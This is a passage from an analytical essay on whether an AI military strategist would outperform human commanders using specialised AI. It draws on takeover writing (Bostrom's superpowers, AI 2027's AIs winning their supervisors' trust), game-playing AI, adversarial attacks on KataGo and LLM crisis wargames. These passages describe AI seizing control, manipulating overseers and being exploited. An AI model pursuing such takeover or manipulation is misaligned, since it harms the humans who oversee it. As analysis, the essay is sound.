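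Germany in 1944 lacked the resources to turn its skill into victory. Napoleon's enemies in 1813 had enough time and troops to learn to avoid him. In Iran, the United States had overwhelming firepower, but an air campaign could not by itself make the surviving government accept American terms.

A better strategist can bring about some of these favourable conditions, for example by choosing a limited aim or by tempting an enemy to commit its reserves in the wrong place. In 1940 the Germans did the second, with a northern attack that drew the best Allied forces into Belgium. But this worked because the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, had decided to send his reserve there, against the advice of some of his generals.

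## Would a general AI strategist beat human commanders who have specialised AI?

No state has yet let a machine plan a war, so past wars cannot show how good a general AI strategist would be. Many writers nevertheless expect advanced AI to win wars. Most of the best-known ones expect it to do so by inventing and building better weapons, not through better generalship.

### Better plans or better weapons?

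The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes closest to describing a machine strategist. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: strategizing, hacking, technology research, manipulating people, making money and improving its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, defines strategizing as a power "for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition".

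Whether an AI has one of Bostrom's superpowers depends on the abilities of the other agents around it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. Similarly, a machine that plans far better than today's military staffs might have no superpower against staffs with specialised AI.

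In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024) expects the advantage to come from research and production. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would produce billions of drones, and superhuman hacking would cripple much of the enemy's force.

Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War, though he acknowledges "many frictions that could slow things down". He says the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000 because its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. He leaves out the Iraqis' many mistakes, which Biddle argued were the reason the new weapons did so much damage.

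Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also emphasise weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI. They see superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. Their examples of possible "superweapons" include sensors that reveal hidden nuclear submarines and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. But they warn that how fast a country can build these may depend on its existing industry. In command, they mainly expect AI to sort through data faster than officers can, and specialised AI could do that.

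*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario, shows how such a lead might arise. An American company runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The copies speed up AI progress only about fiftyfold, because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Officials worry that a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. According to the scenario's own summary, the leading country gains "a decisive technological and military advantage" by default. The AIs use their superior planning mainly in politics, to win the trust of the officials who supervise them.

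In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, compares superintelligence to the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. He points out that the Americans chose not to use their monopoly to win at once, and got the Cold War instead. An overwhelming weapon doesn't decide a conflict unless its owner is willing to use it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the more general argument that a superintelligence would defeat humanity with technology that people do not understand. They do not claim to know which technology. They argue that someone playing against a top chess program cannot predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. That prediction is safe in chess because chance plays almost no part in the game, but friction and chaos are reasons to think that war is different.

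Friction, chaos and adaptation weaken a large lead in weapons less than a lead in planning. An army with overwhelming firepower can withstand late convoys and lost orders, and it depends less on forecasts. Adaptation is a more serious problem, since in Ukraine both sides countered many new weapons within months. An AI that invented weapons faster than the enemy could respond would overcome this limit if factories could produce them quickly enough.

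The enemy might also respond before the weapons exist. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use cyberattacks, or even bomb data centres, to sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival dominance.

None of this is a reason to replace human commanders. Designing a weapon is a specialised task, and engineers can test the result on a firing range. A state with human generals and AI researchers would get the same weapons as a state with an AI strategist. If the two fought each other, the AI strategist could add only better planning. (The comparison may be somewhat artificial, because an AI that could do all of a country's military research could probably learn to plan campaigns too.)

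### Advantages that need no foresight

A machine could be a better strategist than a human without seeing any further ahead, most obviously by deciding faster. The value of that speed depends on how much of an army's time goes into making decisions. Suppose an army takes 24 hours to gather reports, decide and move, and its staff spends six of those hours deciding. With specialised AI, the staff might decide in one hour, which would shorten the cycle to 19 hours. An AI strategist that decided instantly would shorten it to 18 hours, only about 5% less.

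Cyber operations are different because deciding faster can give a machine a large advantage. If an attack takes one minute to carry out and human officers take an hour to choose it, a machine that chooses instantly can make 61 moves for each of theirs. But governments may be least willing to let it act alone here. Hendrycks and colleagues want explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, because machines reacting to one another could start a "flash war" that nobody intended.

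Fast reactions can also protect the less intelligent side. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that a clever intervention in a chaotic system has much less effect if someone with a faster feedback loop keeps correcting for it. A brilliant plan that relied on a long chain of small causes would probably fail against ordinary officers who noticed and responded to each change.

A supreme commander can follow only a few places closely, whereas copies of a program could follow every division at once. The AIs in *AI 2027* eventually number 400,000 and share a single memory. Copies in every headquarters would reduce friction by passing orders down faster and with less misunderstanding. They would have an advantage even when jamming cut them off from one another, because each could work out what the others would do.

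An enemy could exploit the same predictability. In *AI 2027*, China steals an American model. An army that stole its opponent's strategist could run it to see what it would do next. To prevent this, the copies could base some of their choices on a shared list of random numbers, but this would work only as long as the list stayed secret.

Copies of a program also make the same mistakes. If a commander has 11 advisers who are each right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If the commander instead has 11 copies of a program that is right 85% of the time, and the copies always err together, the majority will be right only 85% of the time. Human advisers who went to the same staff college don't err independently either, so the real difference would be smaller. Hill and Blair's proposal to have several independently built systems check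 one another would help.

A machine does not get tired, but human staffs can work in shifts and leave much of their routine work to specialised AI. An AI strategist that never gets tired might also wear out its own army by ordering attacks around the clock.

A more promising advantage is the ability to find plans that work in many possible futures. Suppose the enemy's reserve has a 60% chance of being in the north. A plan designed for that case succeeds 95% of the time if the reserve is there and 10% of the time if not, or 61% overall. A cautious plan that succeeds 75% of the time wherever the reserve is would be better, and choosing it takes no extra foresight. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested asking a machine for plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

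Cautious plans work well despite friction and chaos. An enemy's adaptation is a bigger threat to them, because an intelligent enemy will look for possibilities the planner overlooked. A general AI might overlook fewer possibilities than a human commander. But once someone has thought of a possibility, specialised AI can test plans against it in simulation, and a human commander can then choose the cautious plan too.

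Specialised AI is less likely to help commanders deal with people. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on AI risk, includes persuasion, coalition building and an understanding of groups in strategic ability. Napoleon's enemies had to agree on a common plan before they could beat him in 1813. A machine unusually good at holding an alliance together, or at breaking one up, would have an advantage that no simulation could give a human commander.

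Barak and Edelman doubt that a general AI strategist would beat human commanders who have specialised AI. They observe that a person's superior intelligence is not much help in getting a dog to give up a bone. But offering the dog a sausage often works, and finding out what an ally or an enemy would rather have depends largely on intelligence.

### Where extra intelligence stops paying

Barak and Edelman wrote about whether AI could take control from humanity, but their argument also applies to a war between states. They distinguish work that people can readily judge, such as software, a bridge design or a scientific paper, from long-range strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. They expect AI to excel at the first kind, and they assume for the sake of argument that it will also learn the second. But humans would have their own AI systems for engineering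 and analysis, so a machine strategist's advantage would have to come from strategy alone.

Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence helps less in strategy as the time horizon lengthens, as in weather forecasting, until the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters not to waste time on questions that a simple rule can answer or that nobody can answer. If wars depend mostly on questions that nobody can answer, a more intelligent strategist would have little advantage.

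They also give a reason to expect machines to learn long-range planning slowly. An AI that learns by trial and error has to reach a result before it can tell whether its actions were good. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6% of 100-step attempts will reach a result. A general cannot refight a campaign the way a chess program can play millions of games and go back to any position to try another move.

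Human leaders could also use some of a machine's strategic skill. Barak and Edelman describe an AI adviser that recommends a decision and explains how it would improve something the leader can measure, such as market share. They contrast this with an AI chief executive whose strategy has no short explanation and works only if people keep following it. Such a strategy would be like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. But they note that checking an idea is generally easier than discovering it. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover.

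A commander with an AI adviser would therefore miss only the good plans that nobody could explain to a human. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such plans would be useful in a world as unpredictable as ours. Hill and Blair expect these plans to be the AI's most original, and much of the dispute depends on which pair is right.

Chess is a discouraging precedent for human commanders. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since programs became much stronger, presumably because the human would have nothing to add. Human commanders could become superfluous in the same way, unless the unpredictability of war keeps the AI's advantage small.

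### What Swedish test scores show about leaders

Barak and Edelman cite a study by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues as evidence that leadership depends less on intelligence. Dal Bó and his colleagues compared the occupations of Swedish men with their scores on the army's entrance tests, which range from 1 to 9 and average about 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
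| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

The average doctor scored higher than about 88% of men. The average head of a large company scored higher than about 80%, but earned three times as much as the doctor. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

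These figures are weak evidence about a machine strategist. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, so doctors' high scores may reflect admissions more than the demands of medicine. Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, which suggests that intelligence matters more in bigger jobs. Companies may also choose their leaders badly. Barak and Edelman concede that cleverer leaders might do better, but find it implausible that firms which pay so much would keep making that mistake. All the scores come from humans, so they cannot show what an intelligence far outside the human range would achieve.

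Jeffrey Heninger raises another objection in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). If leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma, and these trade off somewhat against intelligence, companies will settle for lower intelligence scores. This could happen even if the qualities were unrelated. Suppose a man's chance of becoming a chief executive depends on 16 independent and equally important things, such as intelligence, charisma, energy, connections and luck, and companies choose the best one man in 1,000 on the total. The average chief executive would then score about 6.7 on each on the Swedish scale, which happens to match the figure for large companies.

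Intelligence would matter as much as anything else on that list. A machine with superhuman intelligence that was average in the other 15 respects would probably make a poor chief executive. But if it also matched human chief executives in those respects, it would be better than almost all of them.

### Why a smaller gap may still matter

Heninger agrees with Barak and Edelman that chaos limits some skills, but he does not agree that humans with specialised AI could therefore compete with a superintelligence. In the AI Impacts essay, he argues that good rules of thumb for a chaotic world are hard to find and use. More intelligence still helps, though each further gain helps less. People are also bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable. He concludes that the gap between machine and human may be smaller than one would expect, but that nobody has shown it to be close to zero.

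A general AI strategist's advantage depends on how far the best human strategists are from the best possible play. Heninger compares three games. In noughts and crosses, almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, so greater intelligence gives no advantage. Chess programs have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, chaos stops any player from planning more than a few bounces ahead. War seems to contain all three kinds of problem. Planning a supply network is more like chess, while guessing how a government will respond to a defeat is more like pinball.

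Chaos would probably prevent even a superintelligence from predicting an enemy general's thoughts in detail. According to AI Impacts, small errors in a simulation of chaotic neurons typically grow large in about a second, so even a perfect copy of the general's brain would soon behave differently from the original. But a machine could study the general's habits, as good human opponents do, and might learn them better.

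A small advantage in long-range judgement would help an AI strategist but would not be decisive. Suppose a human commander with specialised AI makes the right choice 55% of the time on decisions whose outcomes are years away, and an AI strategist does so 60% of the time. If a war depends on five such decisions and a state wins by getting at least three right, the human wins about 59% of the time and the AI strategist about 68%. Small advantages add up over hundreds of engagements, but a war has few major strategic decisions.

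### Cheap prediction and human judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war. They developed the argument in a 2022 study, *Prediction and Judgment*, and summarised it in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's "Prediction and Judgment" divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning provides prediction, which here means filling in missing information. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap cars increased the demand for roads and mechanics. Cheaper prediction should therefore increase the value of good data and of judgement, which determines what to predict and what to do about it. An AI may be able to predict rain, but a person has to decide whether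 the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella.

Whether a commander should attack depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that an attack has a 70% chance of success. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the commander should attack whenever the chance is above 50%. But if failure would be four times as bad, the chance needs to be above 80%, so the commander should wait. To compare the two outcomes, a government has to decide how many lives a province is worth, and a better forecast doesn't settle that.

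War also offers worse conditions for AI than business. Companies such as Amazon and FedEx collect their data in a stable environment with common standards, while an army's enemies will try to corrupt its data. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make armies more complex and to cause more delay and confusion. They think it will be most useful in tasks that resemble civilian ones, such as logistics and personnel management.

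They also point out that better analysis is useless to leaders who do not listen, and a ruler who ignores his own generals could just as easily ignore an AI strategist. They attribute Russia's intelligence failures before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine more to its leaders' isolation than to poor data.

These are good reasons to keep people in charge of a war's aims, but they do not show that people should plan its campaigns. In 1864 Lincoln set the Union's war aims and left the plan to Grant. A government could give an AI strategist its aims and the losses it would accept, and the AI could refer cases that the instructions did not cover back to the government. This would be hard because governments often change their aims during a war and may not know what they would sacrifice until they have to choose. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that strategy and leadership cannot be automated, but they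 treat AI as a source of predictions. A machine that also devised plans would be doing part of what they call judgement.

### Can a machine make a commander's guesses?

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, are more sceptical still. They argue that AI will always be of limited use in command, at both the tactical and strategic levels. In their view, command in war requires abduction, which means reasoning from incomplete evidence to the best explanation for it, while machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases. They argue that neither can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not solve the problem.

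Suppose a patrol finds a bridge intact and unguarded. An inductive reasoner might recall that the enemy was short of troops in nine out of ten similar cases, and recommend crossing. An abductive reasoner would ask what could explain the unguarded bridge. The enemy might be short of troops, might have set a trap, or might want the bridge for its own counterattack, or an order to blow it up might never have arrived. The true explanation may be something that has never happened before, especially since a clever enemy will try to create situations without precedent. The first premise is therefore plausible.

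Hunter and Bowen also point to undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case. A 2019 paper they cite shows that the card game Magic: The Gathering contains such problems, so no program can always find the best play. But people cannot always find it either, and some still play much better than others.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine discusses a broader objection from the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop, who holds that computation can never produce understanding, so machines will always be prone to stupid mistakes. In one American test, marines turned somersaults and hid under cardboard boxes to get past a program designed to detect human movement. The article takes no position on whether Bishop is right. An AI strategist that won wars without understanding them would be just as dangerous to its enemies as one that did understand them, so the objection matters only if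 machines keep making such mistakes.

The second premise became much harder to defend in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reported that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that the AI far outpaced him near the end. A day after the release, the communities around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of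 VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of the better-known P ≠ NP, which is still unproved.

No earlier proof existed for these systems to copy. To find a proof, a mathematician has to guess which unproved statements might be true and would lead to the result, which is at least very close to abduction. If machine learning is only induction, induction can do much more than Hunter and Bowen supposed.

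But an AI can test its guesses more easily in mathematics than in war. A computer can check every step of a proof, so the AI can make thousands of wrong guesses and discard them with little harm, and the problem does not change in response. A general may be able to find out whether an unguarded bridge is a trap only by sending troops across it, and even a successful crossing may have been luck.

The proofs fit Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would do best where people can judge the result on its own merits. They also show that a long chain of reasoning is not an obstacle in itself. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. A machine strategist would lack a comparable way to check its guesses about an enemy. It could test them in simulations, but the designers' assumptions would determine which guesses counted as right.

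## What do superhuman programs show in games with hidden information?

A program can test a guess in a game by playing on to see who wins, but it can't check a guess about an enemy general the way it checks a proof. Games in which players hide their forces therefore give some of the best evidence on how far a superior planner can get without seeing the enemy.

### Why these games are a better test than chess

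In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and the best move leads to the best position. When pieces are hidden, the value of a move also depends on what the opponent infers from it. A player who attacks only with strong pieces reveals them, so a good player sometimes attacks with weak ones. This bluff works only if most such attacks are made with strong pieces, so the player has to use a mixed strategy, choosing among moves at random with set probabilities, and consider what they would have done with other pieces.

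In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights another piece, and the higher rank usually wins. A player wins the game by capturing the enemy's Flag. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

Fog of War chess uses the ordinary pieces, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Nobody announces check, so a player who overlooks an attack on the king loses the king and the game. Kriegspiel, an older form of hidden chess, was based on a war game used for training in the Prussian army, where Clausewitz served.

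Generals.io is an online game in which each player tries to capture the enemy's general on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares. Armies grow with the territory they hold. Both sides move at the same time, twice a second, and each sees only its own squares and those next to them. Small early mistakes can compound, much as small errors do in a chaotic system. Players also feint on one flank while attacking on the other.

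### How the programs learn and choose their moves

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Stratego program, Ataraxos, learned by self-play. It started with no knowledge of good play and played both sides of every game. After each batch of games, it became a little more likely to repeat decisions that had led to wins. It played 163 million games in all.

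Hidden information can make this kind of learning go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns to beat rock with paper then has to learn to beat paper with scissors, and so on forever. To prevent this, the designers at first pulled Ataraxos strongly towards random play while letting its strategy change quickly. As training went on, they weakened the pull and made the changes smaller.

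A second network was then trained on games the finished program had played against itself. The records of those games included every hidden piece's rank, so the network could learn to guess a piece's rank from how it had moved.

During a match, Ataraxos also searches before each move. It generates many plausible arrangements of the enemy's hidden pieces, tries each promising move against them and plays the game forward 40 moves, choosing for both sides. It averages the results, shifts its usual probabilities somewhat towards the moves that did best, and picks a move at random using the adjusted probabilities. This takes a little over a second.

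The search must not shift the probabilities too far. On the team's rating scale, Ataraxos scored 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it. When the designers removed the pull back towards the trained strategy, the rating fell to 1,733, far worse than without search. The search had found moves that worked against an imagined opponent with Ataraxos's own quirks, which real opponents did not share. A military staff that trusted its simulated enemy completely could make the same mistake.

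Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, use a coin game to show why such searches are risky. Two players secretly choose heads or tails. The first gets one point if both choose heads, two if both choose tails and nothing if they differ. With best play, each chooses heads two-thirds of the time. If the first player assumes the second will do so, always choosing heads looks as good as any other strategy, because heads and tails both earn two-thirds of a point on average. But an opponent who notices will switch to tails, and the first player will then get nothing.

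One remedy is to let the imagined opponent reconsider its earlier choices during the search. Ataraxos instead takes a single limited step away from its trained strategy, which caps both the harm and the benefit of searching.

Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program described in Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026), relies entirely on search. It keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, often hundreds of thousands, and samples a few hundred. From these it builds a tree of possible moves and replies and works out a good mixed strategy for each side. It then extends the tree where that seems most useful and repeats the process until time runs out. Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, estimates the value of the positions at the ends of the tree.

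The Generals.io program does no search. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained it by self-play and rewarded it only for winning (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). It stores what it has seen of the enemy and reads a public scoreboard of each side's total land and army, from which it can infer whether a hidden opponent is expanding or massing troops.

### How far ahead of the best humans they are

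All three programs beat the strongest human players they faced, and none needed a large budget. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Its best-known predecessor, Google DeepMind's DeepNash, cost an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million and lost to most of the top players it met at the 2023 world championship. Obscuro ran on consumer hardware and used Stockfish to evaluate positions. The Generals.io program trained for seven days on four graphics processors and then played on a laptop.

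The table shows each score as a win rate, counting each draw as half a win, and as a gap on the Elo chess rating scale. A win rate of p corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points.

| Game | Human opponent | Program's wins, losses and draws | Win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 15–1–4 | 85% | about 300 |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player in August 2024 | 16–4–0 | 80% | about 240 |
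| Generals.io | "Mithraaaa" | 189–67–0 | 74% | about 180 |
| Barrage, a short form of Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 31–14–5 | 67% | about 120 |
| Generals.io | "shimatetsu" | 32–18–0 | 64% | about 100 |

The shorter matches leave a lot of uncertainty. The 32–18 result, for example, is consistent with a true win rate only slightly above 50%. But the Generals.io program also won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games over two months and came first in all ten weekly rankings.

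Chess engines are much further ahead. The best are rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists, and the best humans a little above 2,800. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because engines now rarely play people, but an 800-point gap would give the human an average score of about 1%. In Go, the gap is large enough that the world's strongest professional, Shin Jinseo, received a two-stone head start and extra time in a 2026 match against the program KataGo, which he won 2–1 (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

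### Is the smaller gap due to hidden information?

Hidden information probably explains part of the difference. Even a perfect player must guess and will sometimes be wrong. Sokota and colleagues note that randomisation can narrow the margins between players, and Zhang and Sandholm point out that a perfect Fog of War player would occasionally lose even to someone moving at random.

But a game with more hidden information does not necessarily have a smaller gap. Each side in Barrage has only eight pieces, so there is far less to hide than in full Stratego, yet Niemeijer did better at it. Barrage games are shorter and involve more gambling, which gives superior skill less time to tell. (He had also already played 50 games against a version without search, so he knew something of its habits.)

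The quality of the program also matters a lot. DeepNash and Ataraxos played the same game with the same hidden pieces, but only Ataraxos beat the best humans. An earlier Generals.io program by two of the same researchers reached only the top 25, and the new one beat it 22–1, with the one loss due to a connection failure. Chess engines have had almost 30 years to improve since they first beat a world champion. These programs are the first to overtake the best humans in their games, so their leads may well grow.

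Experiments with Obscuro suggest that better judgement of positions could improve its play more than extra thinking time. Doubling its thinking time from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second added about 45 Elo points, but doubling it from 8 to 16 seconds added only about 16. When the researchers replaced Stockfish's evaluations with a crude count of pieces and visible squares, the full version scored 82% against the weakened one.

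Some of the lead may also come from speed. In Generals.io, a person has half a second to choose each move, while the program needs about a thirtieth of a second. Nobody knows how a perfect player would score in any of these games, so it is unclear how much of the gap to chess would remain if the programs played perfectly.

### What a modest edge is worth

A modest edge can still be decisive if it applies often enough. A side that wins each independent engagement 60% of the time wins a majority of 9 engagements about 73% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. With the 74% win rate against Mithraaaa, it would have a 94% chance of winning a majority of 9. Similarly, the better player in a single game can gain a little on each of several hundred turns.

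This result depends heavily on the engagements being independent. Suppose that one event early in a war, such as an ally changing sides or an enemy breaking the army's codes, affects every engagement that follows. If the event goes well for the more skilful side, that side wins each engagement 80% of the time, and if it goes badly, 40%. If both outcomes are equally likely, the average is still 60%. But over 101 engagements, the more skilful side almost always wins the war in the good case and almost always loses it in the bad one, so its overall chance of winning is about 51%. Over 9 engagements, its chance would be 62%.

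Skill therefore decides wars made up of many independent engagements, but not wars that depend on a few shared shocks. Smaller shocks matter much less. If the same event moved the more skilful side's chance of winning each engagement only to 65% or 55%, that side would still win a war of 101 engagements about 92% of the time. A good strategist can also try to limit the damage from shocks, for example by changing codes often or not depending on a single ally. Germany's victory over France in 1940 depended on one breakthrough, which better French planning could have made much less likely.

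### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A program can be far better than any human on average and still have a weakness that a poor player can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs.

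In Go, a player captures enemy stones by surrounding them. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, the attacker won 72% of the time. Human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help, and it worked against several other strong programs.

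The attacker found this weakness by playing a huge number of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, starting with weaker versions. It could also check how the copy would reply to any move. The attacker needed less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to train the program to resist the attack. From December 2022, about one in a thousand of its training games started from a position in which the attack was under way, according to FAR.AI's page *Adversarial policies in Go*. The new version beat the original attacker, but the attacker began to win again after the researchers retrained it.

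*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the repaired KataGo of December 2023 at a strong setting. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that this fell to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. Wu then added examples of the new attacks to KataGo's training. Another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo used the larger search.

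The second repair was to train a Go program over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning. The final defender reliably beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it with the larger search. The third repair was to build a program with a different type of neural network, which lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

A mixture of the two types of network did better. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that the mixture substantially reduced the original attack's success rate from an average of about 70%. But Tseng and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable, and they found that resistance to a known attack is weak evidence of resistance to a new one.

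The attack on KataGo suggests that an AI commanding an army could also have exploitable weaknesses, although an enemy would find such an attack harder to carry out in war. The enemy could not fight thousands of practice wars against the AI unless it stole a copy. The AI's owner could also change it after a defeat, whereas KataGo stayed fixed during each test. In the nine-round arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. But the AI might lose a war because of an unnoticed weakness before its owner had time to fix the problem.

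It is not clear whether programs for games with hidden information have similar weaknesses. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for a flaw. Obscuro's top-ranked opponent had a night to study the first ten games. Neither found a reliable way to win. This is some evidence that the programs lack such weaknesses, but Go programs had been beating professionals for years before anyone discovered the ring attack. A program that played a perfect mixed strategy would have no such weakness, but none of these programs is known to play one.

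### What separates these games from war

The rules of these games are fixed and known. A Stratego player does not know where the enemy's strongest piece is, but does know that there is only one and exactly what it can do. In war, the enemy may have a weapon that nobody on the other side has imagined. Generals.io had something similar when its organisers added lookouts and tunnels to the map on two weekends. Straka and colleagues left those games out when they checked their simulator, because the additions were not part of the normal game.

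Exact rules also make millions of practice games possible. The Generals.io simulator can play more than 40 million turns a second on one processor. When the researchers replayed 10,000 real games in it, the simulated board matched the real one on every square after every turn. No model of war is nearly that accurate, and a strategist that practised millions of times in an inaccurate simulator might mainly learn to exploit its errors. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to be useful for problems where people can build a fast and accurate simulator. Supplying an army by rail might be one such problem.

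In these games, pieces always obey orders. In Generals.io, an army of 30 always beats an army of 20 and has 10 left, and no army gets lost on the way. The games therefore test how well a planner copes with poor information and a clever opponent, but they hardly test friction. Designers could add friction by making orders fail at random, but a program would then learn a failure rate that the designers had chosen.

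The players also agree on what counts as winning, and every match in the table was between two sides with directly opposed aims. Neither side had allies to keep, neutral states to alarm or any reason to compromise. Self-play depends on a clear result, because the program learns to favour decisions that led to wins. In war, governments disagree about what would count as victory, and a measure that is easy to count may be the wrong one. For example, a program rewarded for destroying targets would have scored very well in the first month of the 2026 war in Iran.

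## How do language models behave as leaders in crisis wargames?

Since 2024 researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle threats, bluffs and the risk of nuclear war. A model can play a president or a general without practising first, because it can read a description of a crisis and write out its decision. The best Stratego program, by contrast, played 163 million games against itself before it played a champion.

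### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues gave language models control of eight invented nations. All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to foresee, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that arms races developed quickly even from a neutral start. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the eight-nation experiment, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), adds that the most aggressive and erratic model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which favours the answers people prefer.

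*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. But the experts played in teams and the models simulated such teams separately, so they never played against each other.

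Escalation is not unique to language models. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, cite earlier research in which computer assistance made wargames more rational but also led to more use of nuclear weapons.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published a much more detailed experiment. *AI Arms and Influence* describes 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself.

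The players led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads to State Beta's 347, while Beta had 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the enemy's next move. It then publicly signaled its intended action and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time, so neither saw the other's signal until the turn was over.

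The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number but did not show the numbers to the models. Surrender was −95, all-out conventional war was 100, a nuclear strike on a military target was 450 and full-scale nuclear war was 1,000. The side that chose the action with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. A lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won.

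The results against rival models depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
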